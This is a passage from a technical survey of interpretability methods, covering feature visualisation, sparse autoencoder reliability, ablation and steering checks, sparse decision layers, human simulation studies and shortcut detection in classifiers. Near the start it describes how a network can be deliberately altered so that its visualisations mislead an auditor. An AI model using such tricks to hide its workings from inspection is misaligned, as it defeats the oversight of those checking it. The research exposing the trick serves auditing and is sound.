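Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a feature visualisation can be completely unrelated to how a unit responds to photographs. They built a unit *A* that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualisation shows a doughnut. The construction uses an existing feather unit *F*, an existing doughnut unit *D*, and a small classifier *E* that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. With a large constant *k*, it amounts to

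$$B = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE), \qquad C = \mathrm{ReLU}(F - k(1-E)), \qquad A = B + C$$

Let *k* = 100. For a photograph of feathers with *F* = 8 and *D* = 1, the classifier's output *E* is 1, so *B* is 0, *C* is 8 and *A* is 8. During visualisation *E* is 0, so *C* is 0 and *A* equals *D*, the doughnut unit's activation. The optimiser then draws whatever activates the doughnut unit. The classifier can easily distinguish photographs from visualisations because the optimiser starts from noise and its images never look much like photographs. Geirhos and colleagues made this change to every unit in the last layer of GoogLeNet, and accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

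Their other method, which needs no classifier, adds a term to each unit. The term stays at zero for photographs but grows when visualisation pushes activations unusually high. All 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 then had nearly identical visualisations, with no change in accuracy.

Either trick works only if someone deliberately alters the network, which is more of a concern for an auditor examining another company's model than for developers examining their own. So the researchers also tested an unaltered GoogLeNet. In every layer, they compared the activations caused by each class's visualisation with those caused by photographs of that class, on a scale where photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The visualisations' scores stayed close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In most layers, then,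 a synthetic cat's activations were about as different from a real cat's as an aeroplane's were. The test covered one visualisation method and only units in the last layer, but a developer can repeat it on other networks and methods.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that no visualisation of this kind can guarantee an accurate prediction for an arbitrary unit. Suppose the visualisation Φ reveals the images that give a unit *f* its lowest and highest activations, along with those two values. Someone who ignores the images and always guesses the midpoint will be wrong by at most half the range. The theorem states that no prediction rule *D* can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit *f*, there is another unit *f′* with the same visualisation for which

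$$\max_x \left| f'(x) - D(\Phi(f'))(x) \right| \;\ge\; \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

For example, two units could both give 0 for a grey image and 1 for a perfect drawing of an eye, but one stays near 0 until the eye is almost complete, while the other jumps close to 1 at the first trace of it. Their visualisations would be the same, even though a half-drawn eye would barely activate the first unit and almost fully activate the second. A related theorem shows that the visualisation can't guarantee a correct guess even about whether an image's activation is nearer the top or the bottom of the range.

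The theorems cover neural networks in general, including trained ones, and similar results hold for much simpler functions. For example, if a unit is a weighted sum of pixels, the image that activates it most is white where the weight is positive and black where it is negative. This reveals the sign of each weight but not its size. Guarantees require strong prior knowledge, such as a tight limit on how quickly the activation can change.

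These worst-case results don't show that visualisations mislead people about typical units, and in several experiments people used synthetic images to predict activations better than chance. The results also don't rule out learning about a unit by measuring its response to many different inputs. But the same problem affects the photographs that activate a unit most, because knowing which inputs produce its strongest responses reveals little about how it responds to others. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore rather than to confirm, and always alongside dataset examples.

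### Readable features without learned structure

A feature's label may be accurate even if the feature reflects nothing the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). The random copies had learned nothing from text, but in many settings their SAE features got label scores similar to those from the trained models. Scores were near chance in a control that kept the trained weights but replaced each word's input with fresh noise every time the word appeared.

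The likely explanation is that many SAE features fire on a single word. A random network still turns the word "nature" into a similar pattern each time, so an SAE can pick it out, and a language model can easily predict where a feature for "the word nature" will fire. One commenter gave this explanation in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion of the result. The discussion also quoted a passage about a 2023 Anthropic test on a one-layer model with random weights. In that test, many features fired on single words, while others fired on arbitrary parts of contexts such as computer code and had no sensible interpretation.

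Heap and colleagues' measurements support this explanation. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few. A feature that fires on "lawyer", "court" and "verdict" is therefore better evidence of learning than one that fires only on "lawyer", even if both have perfect label scores. Stricter criteria also separate trained models from random ones better. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a search for coherent features among the raw dimensions of three language models. The same search on randomly initialised copies found one candidate in 600 attempts, and it made no sense.

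Korznikov and colleagues took the opposite approach, using a trained model and a partly random SAE. In one version, the decoder columns could move only a limited distance from their random starting directions. This SAE scored 0.88 on labels, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE, and also came close to the trained SAE on probing and editing benchmarks. This looks damaging because the decoder columns are supposed to be the concepts the SAE has discovered.

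However, the limit left a lot of room for learning. Each column had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, so it could gain a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. A shift of 0.6 towards a useful direction is large in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. The encoder could also train freely.

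An SAE with a completely fixed decoder explained only 58% of the variance, and one with a completely fixed encoder explained 60%, compared with 85% for a fully trained SAE. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of features had a label score above 0.7. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the effects of removing features. A trained SAE did 2.1 times as well as an untrained one, but only 1.19 times as well as one with a partly restricted decoder.

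A test on artificial data gives clearer evidence that SAEs can miss the features they are meant to find. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200, whereas a TopK SAE recovered nearly all. With a more realistic mix of common and rare features, TopK recovered 43% and the three other types recovered 7–9%, mainly the most common ones. All four explained 71% of the variance, so reconstruction quality did not reflect how many features each recovered. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a rejection of SAEs.

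### A second training run

If a feature reflects something real in the model, a second SAE trained on the same model should find it again. Paulo and Belrose reported that it often doesn't, even when the only difference is the random seed used to initialize training. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied how agreement depends on the amount of training data. They compared SAEs trained on up to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings agreed and both cosine similarities exceeded 0.7.

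| Training tokens | Shared with reference, BatchTopK | Shared with reference, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, so two SAEs can work about equally well with mostly different features. Some weak matches were meaningless, including one that paired a feature for medical topics such as cancer with a feature for mathematical expressions and code. A strong match paired two features for comparative adjectives. Two of the three published matches have the same index number in both SAEs, which suggests that both SAEs began training from the same random start. SAEs with different starts might agree even less.

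A feature that doesn't reappear in another training run may still be meaningful. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Ghosh et al., 2026) found that unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small groups of dimensions that do reappear, much as two maps can describe the same town using different axes. In that case the group of features is real, but a label for any one of them depends partly on the training run. The paper also found high label scores for SAE features from a randomly initialised GPT-2, although those features did not reappear across seeds. Comparing runs can therefore catch some features with misleadingly high label scores.

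Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) report the most encouraging result in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They trained SAEs of many sizes on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,000. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26–59% of features matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components. They theorize that SAEs learn the most common features first and add rarer ones as they grow. This fits Korznikov and colleagues' results on artificial data, where SAEs recovered mostly common features. A second training run is most worthwhile for checking rare features, which a developer looking for an unusual fault will often depend on.

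Differences between runs can also change an experiment's result. In *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026), changing only the random seed shifted an SAE's score on a test of how well it could control the model by up to 18.4 percentage points.

### Whether the feature affects the output

A feature can pass all these tests without affecting what the model does. *Ablation* checks for an effect by setting the feature to zero and running the rest of the model. The earlier photograph had activations (3, 1, −1, −3), and the SAE gave "water" a value of 4 and "bird" a value of 2. Suppose a classifier scores "waterbird" with weights of (1, 1, −1, −1) on the four units. The score is 3 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 8. Removing "bird" subtracts 2 × (½, −½, ½, −½), which leaves (2, 2, −2, −2) and a score of 8. Removing "water" leaves (1, −1, 1, −1) and a score of 0.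 The score therefore depends entirely on the "water" feature, though a developer who saw that "bird" was active might think the classifier had relied on the bird.

Real SAEs don't reconstruct activations perfectly, so the comparison needs some care. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, compare the reconstruction without feature *j* to the reconstruction with it, instead of to the original activations:

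$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = \phi\big(D(z^{(c)} - z_j^{(c)} e_j)\big) - \phi\big(D(z^{(c)})\big)$$

Here $z^{(c)}$ is the list of feature values in context *c*, $e_j$ picks out feature *j*, *D* is the decoder, and φ runs the rest of the model and returns a score for each possible next token. This way, the SAE's reconstruction errors don't count as an effect of the feature.

Ablation also needs a control, since removing any active features may do some damage. In one of Hoang and colleagues' tasks, Gemma 2 2B had to learn from examples in the prompt which answer went with each pair of words. Removing nine features that were active on nearly every example cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features that were active about as often and as strongly left it at 93.6% on average, so most of the drop was specific to the chosen features.

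Even a specific effect can vary from one context to another. To measure this, Hoang and colleagues scale the effects of one feature in *n* contexts to length 1, giving directions $v_1, \ldots, v_n$, and average their similarity:

$$C_j = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} \langle v_i, v_k \rangle$$

A value near 1 means that removing the feature changes the output in the same way every time. Few features behaved like this in any of the three types of SAE tested. Features involved in copying and rule-following mostly had scattered effects, as expected if they help the model produce whatever word fits the prompt. Features for facts, such as which country a city is in, had more regular effects, but usually in several directions. So a developer should run the ablation on the prompts that show the fault, because an effect measured on other prompts may not hold there.

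A feature may also seem unimportant because other features can replace it. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes three such features in Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. The model could compensate for the loss of any one of them. When the researchers strongly suppressed all three, its recipes and tyre instructions remained grammatical but lost their content.

*Steering* changes a feature by a chosen amount, usually by adding a multiple of its decoder column to the activations. If a feature labelled "coffee" controls how much the model talks about coffee, raising it should increase that talk and lowering it should reduce it. But large changes can break the model. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) includes outputs from a model steered with features whose labels contain "coffee". At strong negative settings, the model produced repeated syllables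 and word fragments in several languages, so the absence of coffee from that text is not evidence for the label.

Trying several strengths helps reveal this problem. In *Steering grids*, one feature's effect seemed to rise and then fall with strength, but the pattern came entirely from the text breaking down. Comparing the feature with a random direction of the same size is a further check. In the astronomy study, a random direction scored 13.4% at the strength used for comparison but 48% at high strengths, so a good score at high strength would have been weak evidence.

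*Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) points out that a completely random direction, used as a control, may disrupt a model simply because it is unlike the model's normal activations. A fairer control uses the decoder columns of other features from the same SAE, applied at the same positions and strength as the original change. That study used 20 of them.

### An order for the checks

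The cheapest tests come first, so that a developer can drop or correct a bad label before paying for another training run.

1. Draw inputs from every part of the feature's range and some on which it is silent. Narrow the label or set a threshold if it fits only the strongest.
2. Write at least ten new inputs that fit the label and ten that fit an unrelated one. Don't use the feature to count cases if it misses many of the first ten or fires on many of the others.
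3. If the feature responds to only one word, label it as that word and not as a broader concept.
4. Ablate the feature on the inputs that show the fault, and compare the result with ablating other features of similar frequency and strength. If nothing changes, try related features together.
5. Steer the feature at several strengths, with other features' decoder columns as controls, and read the outputs to make sure they are still coherent.
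6. Before relying on a rare feature for an important decision, train a second SAE from a different seed and look for a match.

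## Predicting a model's output from a short list of features

A classifier's output depends on all of its features together, so a person can interpret each feature correctly and still not know what the classifier will do. A sparse decision layer should make the output easier to predict, because it uses only a few features for each class. Several experiments have tested whether people can predict the output of a model with a sparse layer, and whether people who can predict a model's output also notice when it is wrong.

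### Refitting the decision layer

To refit the layer, Wong and colleagues run the training data through the trained network, record the features, and rescale each one to have mean zero and variance one, so that the weights are comparable. They then fit a new decision layer with the elastic net. In its simplest form, for predicting a number *y* from a table of features *X*, the elastic net solves

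$$\min_{\beta,\,\beta_0}\; \frac{1}{2N}\lVert X\beta + \beta_0 - y \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\left[\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert\beta\rVert_1\right]$$

Here *N* is the number of examples, β holds the weights and $\beta_0$ is an offset. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α divides it between two parts. The L1 part, on the right, pushes weights to exactly zero. The squared part shrinks weights without removing them and tends to include correlated features together instead of keeping only one. For classification, a different loss replaces the squared error, but the penalty stays the same.

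When λ is large, every weight is zero. As λ falls, more features get a nonzero weight, until the layer is dense. This series of layers is called the *regularisation path*. Suppose three uncorrelated features have correlations of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 with the answer, and α is 1. Each weight is then the correlation minus λ, or zero if λ is larger. At λ = 0.6 all three weights are zero, at λ = 0.2 they are 0.4, 0.1 and 0, and at λ = 0.05 they are 0.55, 0.25 and 0.05.

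Wong and colleagues fit 100 layers along this path, from the smallest λ that leaves no features in the layer down to a thousandth of that value. For ImageNet, this takes about six hours on a single graphics processor. They hold back a tenth of the training data and choose the sparsest layer whose accuracy on that held-back data is within 5% of the best. They describe this threshold as illustrative, so the length of the feature list depends partly on how much accuracy a developer will give up.

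On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 74.03% to 72.24%. It fell further on Places-10, a set of ten kinds of scene, from 83.30% to 77.40%. A classifier for insulting comments improved from 72.72% to 77.14%.

Later methods lose less accuracy when they limit the number of features. *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability via Bayesian Non-negative Decision Layer* (2025) reports 75.7% accuracy on ImageNet with 0.24% of the weights non-zero, which would be about five features per class in a layer with 2,048 features. *QPM* (2025) gives every class the same number of features. When the number varied, classes with short lists got less general features, which were harder to interpret, and overall accuracy was lower.

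### What the largest weights leave out

A developer could read the largest weights of the dense layer without refitting it. To see how much this would miss, Wong and colleagues measured accuracy with only the *k* largest weights, and again with only the remaining weights. The table shows the accuracy of five of their models, in per cent.

| Model | Dense, all | Dense, top *k* | Dense, rest | Sparse, all | Sparse, top *k* | Sparse, rest |
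|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard (*k* = 10) | 74.03 | 58.46 | 55.22 | 72.24 | 69.78 | 10.84 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained (*k* = 10) | 61.23 | 28.99 | 34.65 | 59.99 | 45.82 | 19.83 |
| Places-10, standard (*k* = 10) | 83.30 | 83.60 | 81.20 | 77.40 | 77.40 | 10.00 |
| Film-review sentiment (*k* = 5) | 91.51 | 53.10 | 91.28 | 90.37 | 90.37 | 50.92 |
| Severely toxic comments (*k* = 5) | 71.53 | 50.00 | 50.14 | 67.57 | 50.00 | 50.00 |

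The sentiment model shows the problem most clearly. The dense layer is barely better than chance when it uses only its five largest weights, and removing them barely reduces its accuracy. Someone who read those five features would learn very little about how the model reaches its answers, and might be misled, because the feature with the second-largest weight towards "positive" fires on negative words. The sparse layer keeps all of its accuracy with only five features and falls to near chance without them.

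Places-10 is a milder case. The dense layer reaches full accuracy with just its ten largest weights, but it comes close with just the remaining weights, so the top ten give only one of several sufficient explanations.

Sparsity doesn't always solve the problem. For three of the twelve comment classifiers, including the one in the table, the sparse layer also scored exactly 50% when cut to its five largest weights. Half the comments in each test set were toxic, so this score probably means that the shortened layer gave every comment the same label. Its features might still rank the comments sensibly, but with the cut-off in the wrong place. The test can therefore understate what the top features contain, in both dense and sparse layers.

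*CI-CBM* (2026) shows the same problem in a concept-bottleneck model that learns new classes over time. With a dense decision layer, the top-ranked concepts each added little to the score for one image, and the remaining concepts together outweighed them. The version with a sparse decision layer was slightly more accurate.

### The simulation study

Wong and colleagues then tested whether people could predict the model's output from part of its decision layer. They picked 100 ImageNet classes at random and created ten tasks per class for both the sparse and the dense layer, giving 1,000 tasks for each layer.

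In each task, crowdworkers saw visualisations of five features that the layer used for one class, with the importance of each on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers drew the five at random from the features whose weight was more than 5% of the largest. Without being told the class, the crowdworkers chose which of three photographs best matched the features. The correct answer was the photograph to which the model gave the highest probability for that class, whatever the photograph showed.

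| Share of tasks answered correctly | Dense layer | Sparse layer |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 35.61% | 63.02% |
| Correct photograph shows the hidden class | 44.02% | 72.22% |
| Correct photograph shows another class | 30.64% | 57.33% |

Chance is 33.33%, so people with the dense layer were close to guessing. If people guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it in about 45% of tasks with the sparse layer and 3% with the dense one. The researchers scored each task by a confidence-weighted majority vote of up to five people, so a single person would probably do somewhat worse.

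With the sparse layer, people did far better than chance even when the correct photograph showed some other class, which the overall scores imply was true of roughly three-fifths of the tasks. This helps rule out the possibility that they only worked out the class from the pictures and looked for a photograph of it. They had also learned something about which images of other classes the model would score highly. With the dense layer, people beat chance only when the photograph showed the class.

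### What the result depends on

The three photographs were far apart in the model's ranking. The correct one came from the top 0.01% of images for the hidden class, about five of ImageNet's 50,000. Of the other two, one came from between the 98th and 99th percentiles and the other from between the 90th and 95th. In tests on single units, accuracy dropped sharply when the images were less extreme, and the same could happen here. That would affect how well people do in practice more than the comparison between the two layers, since the researchers used the same percentiles for both.

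The comparison also doesn't show that the sparse layer's features are individually easier to read. The sparse layer used about 39 features per class, so five of them are around an eighth of the list, while five features from a dense layer are a tiny part of its list. People may have done better with the sparse layer because the sample was more representative, because the elastic net selects features more closely related to the class, or both. A comparison with the features that have the five largest weights in the dense layer would have been closer to what a developer without a sparse layer would do.

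The study is also limited by its use of an adversarially trained network, one whose training included images altered slightly to cause mistakes. Such networks tend to produce clearer feature visualisations, while Wong and colleagues say those of standard networks are often hard to interpret. But the study's sparse layer was only 57.65% accurate, about 16 points below the standard dense network, so few developers would choose to use it. For a standard network, photographs might work as well as these visualisations did, since they helped people more than synthetic images in the experiments on single units, but this study didn't try them.

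Finally, replacing the dense layer with the sparse one creates a new model, which may behave differently even though its accuracy is similar. The researchers fit the sparse layer to the labels, not to the dense layer's predictions. Two classifiers that are right on 74.03% and 72.24% of images must disagree on at least 1.8% of them and could disagree on up to 53.7%. A developer who deploys the sparse model avoids this problem but loses some accuracy. One who keeps the dense model has to check that what they learned from the sparse layer also holds for the dense model.

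### Language models as stand-ins for people

Experiments like this are expensive, so some researchers ask a language model to make the predictions instead. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on text classifiers in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They repeated an earlier comparison in which explanations based on SAE features scored above a baseline without explanations, while those based on principal components scored near the bottom. The language models made little use of the explanations, so these scores are weaker evidence for sparse features than they appear.

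The researchers balanced the test so that the classifier was wrong on half of the texts. A language model that always gave the correct label would therefore score 50%. Yet given only the class names, the language models solved the task themselves and scored above 70% on several datasets, which means they made at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. For a classifier of dentists, physicians and surgeons, the SAE explanation of "dentist" included terms such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while the explanation from a dense method included "Scholarship" and "Professor". The language models scored 71.2% with either explanation.

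Hiding the class names, as Wong and colleagues did with people, also means that an explanation can score well just by revealing the class. Poché and colleagues tested a useless explanation that only names the predicted class. When the real names were hidden, it beat every other method because it revealed which anonymous label stood for which class. Any study that hides names should include this baseline and, like the ImageNet study, separately report the cases where knowing the class isn't enough.

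### Predicting an output and judging it

Simulation differs from *error detection*, which measures whether people notice when a model's output is wrong, and from *trust*, which is how readily they believe or follow the model's outputs. If a model is right 80% of the time, someone who predicts its outputs perfectly and always follows them will also be right 80% of the time, and can do better only by recognising some of the model's mistakes.

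Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, measured both simulation and error detection, in studies of four kinds of visual explanation with 950 participants in total. Participants saw one photograph with four possible predictions and an explanation for each. The class names were hidden. For the two methods that use heatmaps, participants chose both the class they thought was correct and the class they thought the model had predicted. Chance is 25%, and these are the results for photographs of birds:

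| Explanation | Model was | Chose the model's prediction | Chose the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | Right | 69.2% | 71.2% |
| GradCAM | Wrong | 53.6% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | Right | 50.4% | 45.6% |
| BagNet | Wrong | 30.0% | 32.0% |

GradCAM heatmaps helped people predict the model's output but not detect its errors. When the model was wrong, people with heatmaps identified its prediction about half the time, but they did no better than chance at finding the correct class.

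The BagNet results show how hard it is to add up evidence by eye. BagNet scores each class by summing the evidence from small regions, and its heatmaps show that evidence directly. Even when the model was right, people identified its answer from the heatmaps only half the time. People would face the same difficulty with a long list of small weights.

Prototype explanations, which match parts of a photograph to parts of training images, did not solve the problem either. People using ProtoPNet, which shows ten prototypes for each class, picked the correct class 54.5% of the time when the model was right. In a separate task, judging one prediction at a time, they believed 73.2% of the correct predictions but also 53.6% of the wrong ones. With ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, people's ratings of how well the image parts matched barely correlated with the model's (0.06).

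*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that Kim and colleagues' study hid the activation values and grouped the prototypes by class, which is not how the models use them, and that it asked for finer ratings than people can give reliably. Kim and colleagues had simplified the displays because people in pilot studies found the originals overwhelming. The results may not fairly represent the models' actual reasoning, but a fuller display might not have helped the participants.

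### Learning a rule from examples

In both the ImageNet study and HIVE, people could see the explanations while they answered. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) gave 1,150 participants a harder test. They first studied photographs with the model's predictions and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then had to predict the model's output on new photographs without heatmaps, which they could do only if they had learned a general rule.

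How much heatmaps helped people predict a model's output depended on the task. One model distinguished huskies from wolves partly by the background, such as snow or grass. Averaged over three sessions, people predicted its output correctly 62% of the time without heatmaps and 82% with GradCAM heatmaps. The model got half of the test photographs wrong, so recognizing the animal wasn't enough to predict its output. Heatmaps helped less with a model that classified leaves, and none of the six heatmap methods helped with a model that confused kit foxes and red foxes.

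This is probably because a heatmap shows which part of an image matters but not what about that part matters. When a heatmap highlights snow, the snow is obvious, but when it highlights a fox's ears, people can't tell whether the ears' shape, size or colour matters. Colin and colleagues found that the methods helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. A well-named feature such as "large ears" could in principle supply the missing information, so the experiment is worth running with sparse features. This study tested only heatmaps. It also found that a standard measure of how faithfully a heatmap reflects the model did not predict how much the heatmap helped people.

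### Short lists of named concepts

Concept-bottleneck models offer a more direct test of short lists, because their features already have names. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) had 705 people classify either emails as fraudulent or legitimate, or birds as one of two kinds of sparrow. Some had no help. Others saw the model's answer alone, the answer with six concepts, or the same display with the option to correct the concepts and see how the answer changed. The model was right on 80% of the items in every condition that included it.

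| Participants' accuracy | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts they could correct | 83% | 83% |

Most of the improvement came from having the model's answer. Adding concepts raised accuracy by only two to four points, and none of those differences was significant. The best evidence that concepts help people detect errors comes from the emails the model got wrong. People who saw the concepts were right on 68% of these, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer, a barely significant difference. Concepts had no significant effect of this kind in the sparrow task.

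People did notice wrong concepts. In the sparrow task, they changed 33% of the concepts that the model had detected wrongly and only 5% of those it had detected correctly. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raised that group's accuracy to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the model's answer alone. The people who used the controls may have been more careful, although excluding those who didn't use them made no such difference in the email task.

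Short lists can also increase trust without improving judgement. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts who could see a model's concepts but not correct them agreed with it 81% of the time, although it was right in only about 70% of cases. Experts who could correct the concepts agreed with its first answer 66% of the time and were more accurate. Bogani and colleagues point out that the study had no group that saw only the model's answer, so the excess trust may not have come from the concepts.

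In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) asked 50 people to judge whether a model had classified an image correctly, given only the model's active concepts. Across a small set of models, people's trust closely followed the share of listed concepts that were really in the image (a correlation of 0.94). Trust was not significantly correlated with the models' accuracy (−0.47). A model can reach the right class through the wrong concepts. One model identified birds with 83% accuracy, although only 15% of the concepts it listed were correct. People who reasonably distrusted its explanations would be mistaken to conclude that most of its answers were wrong.

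### Visible weights and overlooked mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. In the first three, the researchers separately varied whether the model used two features or eight and whether participants could see its weights. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

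Showing people a model's weights helped them predict its output only when the model used two features rather than eight. The two-feature model with visible weights was the easiest to predict, which supports using short lists. The eight-feature model with visible weights was the hardest, even harder than the models with hidden weights.

Better prediction of the model's output did not lead to better decisions. On ordinary apartments, people followed the clear two-feature model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, although accepting its prices would have made them more accurate. The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who could not. The number of features made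 no clear difference.

One likely reason is that the weights distracted people from the unusual layout. Another is that people had to predict the model's price before giving their own. Those who predicted it well had just written down a price that was too high, which may have influenced their own estimate. In the third experiment, people gave their own price before seeing the model, and visible weights no longer made them worse at correcting it. The fourth experiment dropped the prediction step and used only two-feature models. The harm returned, so the prediction step can't fully explain it. The harm largely disappeared when a message warned people about the unusual layout.

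These participants were members of the public pricing one apartment at a time, which is a different task from looking for faults in a model. The researchers looked for faults themselves when they designed the experiment. They saw from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they chose apartments that would expose the mistake. They note that this would have been harder if they couldn't see the weights. A developer can use a sparse decision layer the same way, by looking for a weight that makes no sense and then finding or constructing inputs that test it.

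## Finding and removing shortcuts in a classifier

A *shortcut* is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. A model that estimates age from X-rays of hands might learn that images with a certain hospital's tag come from young children. It would look accurate until another hospital used it. To deal with a shortcut, a developer has to notice it, confirm that the model uses it, and change the model without breaking it. Sparse features could help at each stage, but researchers have tested this much more thoroughly for some stages than for others.

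### From an odd weight to a test

Wong and colleagues looked for faults in two toxic-comment classifiers based on the language model BERT. The first, Toxic-BERT, was known to treat mentions of identity groups as evidence of toxicity. Its successor, Debiased-BERT, was trained in an attempt to remove this tendency.

The researchers gave each model a sparse decision layer and drew a word cloud of the words that activate each feature it used. In Toxic-BERT, words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27% of the word clouds for features that count towards toxicity. This bias was harder to see in the dense layer's features, and measuring it there had required comments labelled by the groups they mention.

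In Debiased-BERT, identity words no longer counted towards toxicity, but they made up 43% of the word clouds for features that count against it, so the training seemed to have reversed the bias. To check, the researchers added the word "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that the sparse model had classified correctly. The sparse model classified 74.4% of the altered comments as non-toxic, and the original dense model did the same for 62.2%. The sparse layer had therefore revealed a fault that was also in the dense model, the one a developer would probably deploy.

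The 62.2% may include some comments that the dense model already misjudged, because the researchers selected comments by the sparse model's answers. The size of the effect is also unclear. In the published examples, the toxicity score starts at 0.51 or 0.52 and falls to between 0.45 and 0.49, a small change that crosses the 0.5 threshold. A developer who repeats this test should record the change in score and also try a neutral word, since any extra word might push a borderline comment across the threshold.

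The word clouds can also be used to generate edits automatically. For a classifier of film reviews, the researchers picked a feature activated by a positive word and replaced that word with one that pushes the feature the other way. When "something likable about the marquis" became "something irritating about the marquis", the score fell from 0.73 to 0.34. Such edits changed the sparse model's answer 73.1% of the time and the dense model's 52.2%. This shows that the features selected by the sparse layer matter more to its output. These changes don't reveal a shortcut, because a good classifier should also change its answer when "likable" becomes "irritating".

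### Describing the pattern in photographs

Image features have no word clouds, so Wong and colleagues asked crowdworkers to describe them. The researchers showed images that strongly activated each feature from two different classes, because images from one class share too many things to reveal which one the feature tracks. Pictures of baseball players, for instance, may all contain caps, gloves and a fence. If the two sets share only a fence, the feature probably tracks the fence. The crowdworkers said whether they saw a shared pattern, described it, and judged whether it belonged to the object or to its surroundings.

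They identified a pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse layer than with the dense one. They also judged a smaller share of the sparse layer's patterns to be part of the background, so the sparse model may rely somewhat less on backgrounds. The researchers then edited photographs by hand to test some suspected shortcuts. Adding a chain-link fence changed the sparse model's prediction to "ballplayer", and adding water changed it to "snorkel". Edits like these worked consistently on the sparse model but only sometimes on the dense one.

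### Mistakes that depend on one feature

One can also start from a particular mistake. Suppose a model scores a photograph 12 for "maraca" and 11 for the correct class, and a feature that tracks red tips adds 3 to the "maraca" score and nothing to the other. Setting that feature to zero lowers the "maraca" score to 9, so the model classifies the photograph correctly. Wong and colleagues found that they could correct over 30% of the sparse model's ImageNet errors by zeroing one feature per image.

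To test whether people could see what had triggered the feature, the researchers showed crowdworkers the misclassified photographs with visualisations of two features, the top one for the predicted class and the top one for the correct class. The crowdworkers did not know either class. As a control, the researchers replaced the predicted class's feature with a random one.

| Feature shown | People said it was in the photograph | People said it matched better than the correct class's feature |
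|---|---|---|
| Top feature for the predicted class | 70.7% | 60.1% |
| Random feature | 16.6% | 10.6% |

People could usually see the pattern that had misled the model. But a random feature is a weak control because it is probably inactive in the photograph. A stricter control would use another strongly active feature that played no part in the error. This would test whether people can identify the cause of a mistake or only recognise what the model has detected.

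A visible pattern isn't necessarily a shortcut. If a photograph contains two objects and the model names the wrong one, the feature behind the mistake has correctly detected something that is there. Zeroing the feature doesn't repair the model, because the researchers needed the correct answer to know which feature to remove, and removing it from every image could make correct predictions wrong. The result is more useful for deciding what data to collect. In the maraca case, the researchers suggest adding training photographs of maracas without red tips.

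All these experiments compare a sparse decision layer with a dense one. They give good evidence that the sparse layer makes faults easier to see, but none had a group of people look for the same faults by reading the model's mistakes.

### A shortcut that nobody has named

Identity words were an obvious shortcut to look for in a toxicity classifier, but a developer may not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help in that case in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted shortcuts in training images of hands, knees and dogs by adding a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the artefact to other images made it assign more than 85% of them to that class, and as sound if it assigned fewer than 10%.

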